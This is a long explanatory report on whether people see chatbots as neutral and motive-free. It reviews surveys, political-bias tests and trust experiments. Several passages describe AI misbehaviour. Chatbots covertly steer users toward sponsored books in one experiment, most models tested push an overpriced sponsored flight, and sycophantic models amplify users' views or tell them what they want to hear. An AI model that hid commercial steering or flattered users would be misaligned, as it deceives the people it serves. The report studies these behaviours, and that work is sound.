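Several American interviewees considered chatbots unbiased because they draw on news outlets with different points of view. An Indian interviewee used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. Americans hoped to get views from across the whole political spectrum, while many Indians wanted to avoid traditional media altogether.

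The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Every single source has a slant.
2. A chatbot draws on many sources with different slants.
3. When the chatbot combines them, the slants cancel out.

So the answer is balanced.

The slants of different sources cancel out only if they point in different directions and carry similar weight. If a chatbot finds ten articles in favour of a new tax and two against, a faithful summary of all twelve will favour the tax. Counting sources doesn't help much when some repeat one another, and anyone who wants to push a story can publish it many times. Networks of pro-Kremlin websites did this before chatbots existed, and NPR reports that at least one now uses AI to produce more articles.

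The Indian interviewees who wanted to escape the media's bias used chatbots whose models had learned largely from text that included those same media. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the *Washington Post* that training data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. That slant would remain even if the biases of Indian news outlets cancelled each other out completely.

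Only one of CNTI's 53 interviewees, an American, asked what percentage of an answer came from each source. This person imagined telling a chatbot that had relied 70% on Fox News to "keep it 50/50" next time. To follow that instruction, a model would have to recognise which way an article leans. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* and found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content and only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A chatbot that reports having balanced its sources may therefore have misjudged which way they lean.

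Using several sources protects a reader from one outlet's omissions, and a chatbot can collect in seconds what would take her an hour to find. She benefits more from this if she asks for each side's best argument, with its source, than if she asks for a single answer and assumes the chatbot has already weighed the arguments.

### "It has no opinions, so it cannot be biased"

An American interviewee told CNTI that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information. The interviewee was assuming that bias comes from having an opinion. A related belief, that a machine has no reason to lie, is about motives, whereas the interviewee's argument would hold even for a machine that wanted something, as long as it took no side.

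Other interviewees disagreed. One called chatbots a "black box" and worried that they might promote products without revealing a financial interest. CNTI found people on both sides in both countries, and neither group could say much about how chatbots work. Several tried to explain their view and gave up, including one who wondered, "Where does it get the information?"

A source can be biased without having an opinion, which this reasoning overlooks. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy gives a biased reading every time, though it has no view about anyone's weight. A model's answers can likewise favour one party whether or not the model has anything that counts as a political belief. Experiments on perceived objectivity test whether people judge a source as fairer because it is a machine. Researchers have separately tested, in several ways, whether a model's answers are in fact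 fair.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, and made 180,126 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works.

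Westwood and colleagues chose questions of value that facts alone can't settle, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. This makes it less likely that raters were calling true statements slanted because they hurt their party. Democrats, Republicans and independents also all saw some left-wing slant, so the result doesn't come from one party's grievances. But the raters were American, and people in a country with a different political centre might place the same answers elsewhere on the political spectrum.

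People's rankings of models by slant are less stable than their views of which way the models slant. In May 2025, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) ranked OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini as the most neutral. By late summer, respondents placed Grok furthest to the left, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI.

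In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked newer models the same study's questions. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) requested answers of no more than 30 words and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

| Model | Result in the *Post*'s test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model behind ChatGPT | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers, only right-leaning ones once |
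| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only left-leaning arguments in 43%, both sides in 57% |
| Gemini | Both sides in more than 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left-leaning ones |
| Arya | Left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones |

Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and Google said the same about the few one-sided answers from Gemini. The 30-word limit probably made answers more one-sided, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini fitted in both sides almost every time. Schaul also asked each model every question five times and found that the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable.

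Arya is the best example of how a chatbot can be biased without having an opinion. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "conservative principles", yet most of Arya's arguments favored the left. Nobody at Gab wanted that slant. It could have come from the training text, or from the people who scored the model's replies during training.

Other tests also find political slant, though their results differ for some models. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study of models from several companies, carried out in February and March 2026. The researchers warn against using chatbots for political advice. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned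 left and those from Grok mostly leaned right. The *Post* found that Grok leaned left more often, but it asked about contested policies, while Forum AI asked about news. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and identified Grok as the one that had changed noticeably with the politics of Washington.

Despite these disagreements, one slanted model is enough to refute the argument that a chatbot *cannot* be biased. Forum AI's study is harder to use as a measure of slant alone. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection", so an answer with one poor source and no political slant would count towards that figure. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

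The claim that a chatbot has no opinions is also doubtful. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained its models, including one in which the model is "generally happy to offer opinions or views" but holds back on subjects such as abortion and gun control. When Claude declines to take a side on abortion, the refusal is a result of that training, and the user learns little about whether the model would lean one way if it answered.

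A chatbot has no vote, party membership or friends to offend, but it can argue for either side on request, and a short instruction can change its answers. When Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral, the answers showed more ambivalence and respondents found them more neutral. The company behind the product usually writes such instructions, so a user who relies on a chatbot's neutrality is relying on the company's choices.

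### Why tests of neutrality disagree

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their own models for political bias, and their results look far better than the *Post*'s. Much of the difference comes from what they count as neutral.

Anthropic tests models with pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican policy. A second model grades whether the two replies show similar depth and effort. Across 1,350 pairs in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* reported a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1.

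A model can do very well on this test and still lean to one side when asked a plain question. It could write equally good essays for both parties but simply answer yes when a user asks whether to abolish the death penalty. Grok was near the top of Anthropic's ranking in the same year that Hall's respondents placed it furthest left.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for bias within single answers. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings for each topic that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults:

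- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant, a political form of sycophancy
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found that its models were close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on emotional ones, with the most bias in response to angry liberal wording. Biased answers often presented a political opinion as the model's own, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that chatbots have none.

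OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes responses to requests for recipes and code, so it is little help in judging how often answers to political questions are biased. The questions in OpenAI's test were also gentler than the *Post*'s. One neutral example is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the model can answer it without picking a side. The test also left out web search, so it didn't examine the kind of answer that some people trust because the chatbot gathers many sources.

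Hall objects to companies grading themselves. A model with a slant may miss the same slant in what it grades, and in his research, models' ratings often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the grading is consistent but not that it is fair, because two models with the same slant would also agree. The two models also didn't always apply the same standard of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

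At least five meanings of "neutral" are in play, and an answer can satisfy one while failing another.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Who tests for it | What can pass and still seem unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal help for both sides | Anthropic | One-sided answers to plain questions |
| Both sides in every answer | Schaul | A case for a position that almost nobody defends |
| No slant that readers notice | Westwood and colleagues | An omission that readers fail to spot |
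| No opinions of the model's own | OpenAI, as one of five faults | A selection of facts that all favour one side |
| Going where the evidence leads | Tests of accuracy | Nothing, on factual questions; on questions of value there is no such test |

No model can meet all of these standards of neutrality at once. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. If neutrality means presenting both sides, only Gemini was neutral. Someone who thinks conquest is plainly wrong would say that Gemini made a bad idea seem more respectable than it is. Many scholars also argue that a middle position is itself a position and tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

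Most people seem to want balance on contested questions. In Hall's data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above answers that favoured their own party. That preference suits questions about values, where a reader can weigh both cases and decide for herself, but it can do harm on questions of fact. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more damage to society, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that reply. The woman with high blood pressure would be no better off with a chatbot that gave equal space to the views that her painkiller is safe and that it isn't.

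## Do people think a chatbot has motives, and that it can lie?

People attribute weaker motives to machines than to people, and they trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Both attitudes fit the belief that a chatbot has no reason to lie. That belief doesn't account for the motives of the company behind the chatbot.

### The no-motive argument

The reasoning goes like this:

1. People deceive others when they have something to gain.
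2. A chatbot wants nothing, so it has nothing to gain.
3. So it has no reason to deceive me.

Even if the three statements are true, they don't show that the chatbot won't mislead people, though most people would conclude that. A holiday brochure has no motives either, but it can make a hotel beside a motorway look peaceful because the person who wrote it wanted to sell rooms.

A chatbot without desires can mislead someone for similar reasons. Its developer may have trained it on ratings from people who liked agreeable replies, so it tells the woman with high blood pressure what she hopes to hear. The company running the product may have instructed it to favour certain brands, perhaps because a drug maker paid for that.

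The no-motive argument is partly right. A chatbot won't recommend a more expensive painkiller because it needs the money, and it has no past mistake of its own to cover up. If a pharmacist earns a commission and a chatbot's owner doesn't, there is less financial reason to distrust the chatbot's advice. But the woman would have to ask about the owner's income to know that, and the no-motive argument gives her no reason to ask.

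The claim that a language model wants nothing is also disputed, since philosophers disagree about what would count as a goal in such a system. Ren and colleagues found that models under pressure contradicted the answers they gave when asked neutrally, which shows that deciding whether a model has goals won't tell a user whether to trust its answers.

### Do people see motives in a machine?

*Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) examines how customers react to offers from an AI or a human. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more warmly to a human. The researchers traced both effects to the intentions customers saw behind the offer. Customers thought the AI was less selfish than a human when the offer favoured the seller,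 and less kind when it favoured the customer.

This is close to the no-motive argument, under which a machine has no reason to cheat a customer and no reason to help her either. But the leniency is misplaced, because a company gains the same amount from a high price whether a salesman or a program announces it. Garvey and colleagues raise an ethical concern that customers are more willing to accept the high price from the program. They also found that people saw stronger intentions in an AI with human-like features, so a chatbot that talks like a friend may get less leniency than a plain pricing program.

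People are willing to say that a machine has lied. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave participants a story about deception in which the speaker was either a human or a robot. Participants judged that the robot intended to deceive, called its statement a lie and blamed it, all about as much as they did with the human.

The two results are compatible. Kneer's readers judged a deception that the story described to them, while Garvey's customers had to guess the motive behind an offer. Someone can accept that a machine could lie and still not expect the one she is using to do so. The woman asking about a painkiller is like Garvey's customers, because nobody has told her that there is anything to look for.

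Users of real chatbots mostly encounter something milder than a lie. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 about deceptive output from ChatGPT. They counted any false, inaccurate or misleading information as "banal" deception, whether or not it was intended. People most often encountered oversimplified and outdated answers. They grew more cautious afterward, but trusted ChatGPT more when they saw advantages in using it.

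Zhan and colleagues define deception much more broadly than lying. An outdated answer about football fixtures is inaccurate, but calling it deceptive suggests a motive that most users probably wouldn't see. That could be one reason wrong answers do so little lasting damage to trust. A friend who said three false things in a month would start to look dishonest, while a chatbot with the same record would only look unreliable on some subjects.

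Many Americans doubt that AI is impartial. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. 32% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% said not much or not at all. 23% had that much trust in it to make ethical decisions. Questions about AI making decisions may have led people to think of a program that screens job applicants more than a chatbot that answers questions. Still, the results count against the idea that the public generally thinks a machine is fair because it wants nothing.

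### What happens when people are told a chatbot's motives?

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers asked 310 people to try a mental health support chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and a third that it was manipulative. Half of each group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and half to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The researchers compared people who used the same software, so only the introduction differed.

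Afterwards, 88% of the people who had heard that the chatbot was caring thought it was, and 79% of those who had heard that it had no motives thought it was neutral. Only 44% of the third group thought it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot had a caring motive also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

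By Jacovi and colleagues' test, any trust that came from the introduction was unwarranted, because all three descriptions were of the same software. But sorting people by the motive they *perceived* exaggerates the introduction's effect. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might decide that the chatbot was caring and also rate it highly, whatever the researchers had told her.

The people in this study who trusted the chatbot most thought it wanted to help, not that it wanted nothing. The 79% shows that people readily accept the no-motive description when someone offers it, but it doesn't measure how many would have thought of it themselves.

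The experiment used GPT-3, which was far less capable than current models, and few people in 2023 had used a chatbot for long. A one-line introduction probably influences someone less if they have talked to ChatGPT every day for two years. The experiment was also about mental health support, where caring matters more than it does for a question about drug interactions.

### A chatbot with somebody else's motive

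Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot has instructions to sell. They let 2,012 regular e-book readers browse a catalogue of Kindle titles and choose one to receive. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the titles as sponsored in their own records, without telling the readers. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and a reader choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time.

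Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The researchers told three other versions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting the promotion |
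|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking people which books the chatbot had favoured and calculating the share of their answers that were right, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Most people scored zero. When the chatbot was persuading openly, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had pushed. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they sold the books.

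The chatbots in this experiment had no more desires than other chatbots. They steered people because they were instructed to, a possibility the no-motive argument doesn't account for.

The result also suggests that correcting people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives may do little to protect them. Participants who saw the labels knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, yet 55.5% still chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Beliefs about motives can't be the main reason people follow the chatbot's steering if they do so almost as often when they know about the motive. They may just find a fluent case for a particular book persuasive.

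The stakes were low, however, because the book was free and most participants preferred a dollar when Salvi and colleagues offered to swap. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else. When they learned which titles were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points. The experiment is evidence of steering rather than lying, since a chatbot can promote a novel without saying anything false.

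Steering can cost people money. In a test of 23 models that *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) summarises, most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a gentle nudge in their instructions. Some didn't, which suggests that training can make a model resist its operator's commercial wishes. *Just Ask for a Table* also tested four requests that a customer without technical skills could add to her question. The most effective was to ask for a table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero across two OpenAI models, probably because a table puts the prices side by side.

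### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

If people applied the lesson of these experiments, they would trust a chatbot about as much as they trust the company that instructs it. Many don't. The best-known evidence comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with around 1,000 people at a time from about 70 countries. The organisers asked how far people trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and how far they trusted AI companies to do what is right. As the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports, chatbots came out ahead in three separate rounds in 2025. Agnew, the project's research director, gives these figures:

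| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 15.5% |
| AI companies | 34.6% | 36.9% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of them trusted chatbots without trusting the companies. The totals don't prove the project's stronger claim that people trust the tools "while distrusting the companies that build them", because the 36.9% who distrusted the companies could all be people who didn't trust chatbots either. Some people surely do trust chatbots and distrust the companies, but only the individual answers can show how many.

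Another figure from the project has been widely repeated in a form that the survey question doesn't support. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people "trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". Two newsletters, *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), instead report that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

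The newsletters' wording is almost certainly the right one, because it matches the question in the project's own snapshot. Two separate percentages can't show how many people trust one thing more than another. These two imply only that at least 30% of participants trusted their chatbot and did not trust elected officials. When the organisers asked for a direct comparison, 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

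The level of trust also depends on which survey rounds the project counts. *How the World Lives with AI* puts trust in chatbots at 55%, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 50% across three rounds combined. These figures are well above the roughly one-third who trusted AI companies. But the participants had joined an online discussion about AI, and people who do that are probably more comfortable with the technology than most.

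Polls from 2026 show even less trust in the companies. In June, 69% of Americans told CNN they had only a little trust or none in AI developers to act in users' interests (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Most US voters doubt that the people running AI companies will make decisions in society's interest (Johnson, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, 2026). Three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of the big AI firms (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026).

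These polls covered only Americans and Britons and asked different questions from the Global Dialogues, which draw on about 70 countries. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that trust in the companies collapsed within a year. CNN's 69% also includes people who trust the companies a little.

### How can someone hold both views?

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. "Act in your best interests" may remind people of the last time a chatbot helped them, while "do what is right" may make them think about a company's conduct in general. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in AI companies partly by asking whether the makers of language models put safety over profits, and trust in the technology by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots". Only the question about the companies mentions a conflict of interest,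 so a gap between the two scores would not be surprising.

A person can reasonably think that a company is careless with her data and that its chatbot gives good answers, just as she can enjoy driving a car from a manufacturer that cheated on emissions tests. She also has different evidence about each, because she knows the company from the news and the chatbot from hundreds of conversations, most of which seemed to her to go well.

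The question in the Global Dialogues was about acting in people's best interests, so at least some participants seem to have credited the chatbot with something like good intentions of its own. This makes their trust in the chatbot harder to square with distrust of the company's intentions than if they had trusted only the chatbot's ability. But *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that most participants did not believe that AI genuinely cares, so perhaps they meant only that its advice tends to be good for them.

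Trusting a chatbot but not the company behind it becomes hard to defend when the company has an interest in the answer. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure distrusts the chain that owns her pharmacy but trusts the pharmacist. That makes sense, because the pharmacist has a licence to lose and can refuse an order to push a harmful product. A chatbot's ability to refuse comes from its training, usually by the company that the user distrusts.

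Some users do connect a chatbot with the company behind it. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks in 2024. For some, the familiar app made the chatbot easier to start using. Others carried over their suspicion of Snapchat as a business that profits from data and advertising. One participant complained about the adverts it kept sending: "It's shoving in my face that it's all about earning money." The group is too small, and too close to the researchers' own social circles, to show how common this is, but the study suggests that people find it harder to separate a chatbot from its maker when they can see how the maker earns money.

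### Has advertising changed these beliefs?

Advertising has since reached much larger chatbots. OpenAI (2026) began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February, for logged-in American adults on its free tier and its cheaper Go subscription. In *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, Kitson (2026) describes a preliminary study of 50,000 prompts. It found that by August, ChatGPT was showing adverts in 25 to 30% of commercial searches, about as often as Google's AI Mode. The belief that a chatbot has nothing to sell is therefore no longer true of the product many people use.

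Before the launch, people expected adverts to bother them. In late January 2026, 63% of 1,085 US adults surveyed by the polling company Ipsos said adverts in AI search results would make them trust the results less, according to eMarketer's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, of whom 56.3% expected adverts in chatbot replies within a year and only 4.2% found them acceptable. More than a third of the written comments raised trust and objectivity. One respondent worried about adverts because "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence", and Salvi and colleagues later found something similar.

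People's expectations of how they will feel are a poor guide to what they later do. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The company has an interest in that result, and people who lost trust and left might not be counted in it. But the result could still be right, since search engines have carried adverts for decades without losing their users. To settle the matter, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question about motives before and after they started seeing adverts. The surveys from January 2026 and earlier can't provide that comparison, and the later polls on AI companies covered the makers, not the chatbots.

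OpenAI also says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, the adverts resemble the versions of Salvi and colleagues' experiment in which sponsored books only appeared first, and few people changed their choice. The effect was large only when the chatbot promoted books in the conversation. Users are unlikely to be able to tell from their own conversations whether promotion is shaping the answers. In the experiment, 85% of participants reported no bias at all when the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose.

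## What is the machine heuristic, and how well has it held up?

People may also believe a chatbot without reasoning about its sources, opinions or motives. According to the theory of the machine heuristic, signs that a source is a machine can be enough to make people believe it, because they bring to mind a rule of thumb that machines are accurate, objective and secure. The evidence is mixed. People who agree with the rule tend to give machines higher ratings, but on average people rate a human source slightly above a machine.

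### From a cue to a judgement

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, introduced the machine heuristic in *The MAIN Model* in 2008. In his account, some feature of a technology gives the user a cue that brings a rule of thumb to mind. The user applies the rule to infer the quality of the content, then judges its credibility accordingly.

Suppose the reply to the woman who asked about a painkiller is labeled "AI assistant." If she notices the label, it may remind her of a rule she already holds, that machines don't take sides. She then sees the reply as objective and believes it, although the label contains no information about painkillers. The rule also has to seem relevant. It applies if she is wondering whether the reply is slanted, but it may never come to mind if she is wondering whether the advice suits her own medical history.

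All of this can happen without her realising it, but Sundar says people can also apply the rule deliberately, as one consideration among several.

The model implies that an interface that looks mechanical should trigger the heuristic, while a human-like one should weaken it by bringing to mind rules about people instead. A chatbot is labeled "AI" but talks like a person, so the theory's prediction is less clear for chatbots than for ticket machines.

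Sundar based the idea on an earlier experiment in which people read identical news stories but were told different things about who had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that the computer had no such advantage in credibility or liking, and that it had selected the stories, not written them. The participants' favourite source was other users. The experiment therefore gives little support for a rule about whether a machine's own statements are true.

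Still, the theory clearly predicts that strong believers in the rule will rate a machine above a human who gives the same message, while weak believers will rate the two about equally, because a rule can influence only people who hold it. Belief in the rule shouldn't affect how people rate a human source, because a human doesn't bring the rule to mind.

### Experiments in which believers favoured the machine

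Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, found this pattern among 160 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants looked for a plane ticket with the help of either a machine or a human chat agent, which found a flight and asked for their credit card details. Those helped by the machine said they were more willing to give their details than those helped by the human.

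The researchers had also measured belief in the heuristic with five statements about machines. Stronger believers were more willing than weaker ones to give their details to the machine, but no more willing to give them to the human. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the type of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the heuristic. Sundar suggests that people think machines don't gossip or have criminal plans for their data, which is the no-motive argument again.

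However, the experiment was about keeping a card number safe, and a person can trust a booking program to do that while doubting its flight information. Participants also stated only what they intended to do.

Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, tested the prediction on something closer to a chatbot's answer. They gave people a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany and told them that either a journalist or a news algorithm had written it. In fact, a person had written both versions. Among the 394 participants who had an opinion on the issue, the supposed author made almost no difference to average trust in the article.

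But it did matter how strongly people agreed with statements such as "if a machine does a job, then the work was error-free". Wischnewski and Krämer's regression coefficients give this formula, in which both trust and belief run from 1 to 7:

human author's advantage in trust = 0.95 − 0.22 × belief score

The algorithm and the journalist are level at a belief score of about 4.3. The algorithm leads by about 0.4 points among people with a score of 6, and the journalist leads by about 0.5 among those with a score of 2. The average participant scored 3.79, close to the point where the two are level.

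This supports half of the theory's prediction. Strong believers favoured the machine, as predicted. Weak believers should have been indifferent, but they must have leaned towards the journalist, because the machine and the journalist did equally well overall.

Readers who disagreed with the article trusted it about equally whether they thought a human or an algorithm had written it, although Wischnewski and Krämer had also expected an AI author to make unwelcome arguments easier to accept. Readers who agreed with the article trusted it less when they thought an algorithm had written it, which is the only reason the AI label narrowed the gap in trust between the two groups.

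### How do researchers measure the belief?

Many of these experiments used short lists of statements that varied between studies. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a standard scale using three surveys with 1,129 people in total. They drew up possible items from the theory and from 270 people's answers to open questions. They then gave the items to another 448 people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items people answer in similar ways, to group the items. A survey of 411 more people confirmed the grouping.

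The finished scale uses seven items to measure how strongly a person holds the heuristic, and a strong belief should raise a person's score on all of them. Yang and Sundar also identified six groups of descriptions that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Together these groups make up the belief, but a person can think machines are fair without thinking they are expert.

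In Mayer and colleagues' terms, "expert" is about ability and "fair" is about integrity, but none of the six names suggests benevolence. "Rigid" and "superfluous" are unflattering, so even people's ordinary idea of a machine includes reasons to doubt it.

Other studies measured agreement with such statements on scales from 1 to 7. Waddell asked people whether a news story by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias", and average agreement was 2.89. Wischnewski and Krämer asked whether a machine's work was objective, unbiased, accurate and error-free, and average agreement was 3.79. Both are below the midpoint of 4, so participants in each study were, on average, at least slightly inclined to reject the rule when they saw it in writing.

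That fits YouGov's finding that only a third of Americans trust AI to make unbiased decisions. But "must be" is a strong claim, and people who reject it may still think a machine is more likely than a person to be objective. People can also disagree with a rule on a questionnaire but follow it without noticing.

The definition of the machine heuristic has also changed. In 2008 it was about objectivity and freedom from ideological bias, in Sundar and Kim's experiment it was about security, and later studies added accuracy and precision. A person could hold any one of these beliefs without the others, so two experiments on "the machine heuristic" may be testing different beliefs.

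### The negative machine heuristic

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, describe two opposite rules. The positive machine heuristic is that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and the negative one is that they can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. The researchers studied content moderation, in which a platform decides which posts to take down. Users' trust in other people, fear of AI, political ideology, and heavy, skilled use of technology helped predict which rule they would apply. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

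Some people may therefore turn to a chatbot more because they distrust the human alternatives than because they admire machines, like the people CNTI interviewed who used chatbots to escape biased news. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to in each: an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a friend their own age, an adult or a priest. The situations included wanting to know what year the light bulb was invented and wanting revenge on someone.

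Students chose an adult 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. They mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often.

The experiment's format could have produced some of that last result. Each student had to pick one of five advisers, so a student who ruled out the priest had to choose from the other four, including AI. A better test would let people rate each adviser separately or choose none. The sample was also small, and all the students were studying psychology or nursing at one university. Molina and Sundar's result is better evidence for the link, but neither study shows that distrust of people causes trust in AI.

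One person can also hold both the positive and the negative rule. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults a fact-check by either a human or an AI. Both rules helped predict how much people trusted the fact-check. The negative rule was more likely to come to mind when the fact-checker said it had relied on evidence than when it said it had looked for typical features of fake news. This was so even though people understood the evidence-based method better. Perhaps people think a machine can spot features but that weighing evidence takes human judgement.

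Liao told Penn State that the positive and negative views can cancel each other out, which would explain why studies that only compare AI with humans get inconsistent results. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the positive view can explain a preference for the machine, the negative view can explain a preference for the human, and the two cancelling out can explain no preference. To be testable, the theory has to specify in advance which view a given task will trigger.

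### Do people rate machines above humans?

Researchers in Germany expected a chatbot to have an advantage in health advice. In February 2024 they asked 1,059 people to imagine a friend who was thinking of buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone then read the same information about the particles, but some thought it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt".

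| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Chatbot | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the source | 5.11 | 5.64 |
| Credibility of the information | 4.96 | 5.38 |

People also saw the scientist as more objective than the machine, the reverse of what the heuristic predicts. The researchers had expected a reply that appeared bit by bit, as in a live chat, to seem more human and therefore less objective than a block of text. Instead, people rated the gradual reply as more objective, whichever source it came from.

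As the theory predicts, people who found a source objective nearly always found it trustworthy as well. But they gave both ratings in the same sitting, and someone who likes a source may rate it highly on everything, so the link doesn't show that perceived objectivity led to trust.

The comparison also put the chatbot at a disadvantage. A professor's title triggers the heuristic that experts are right, and the text ended by recommending the sunscreen, when people may prefer recommendations from a human. The result therefore doesn't show how a chatbot would compare with an unqualified stranger. Even so, the chatbot's scores were well above the midpoint.

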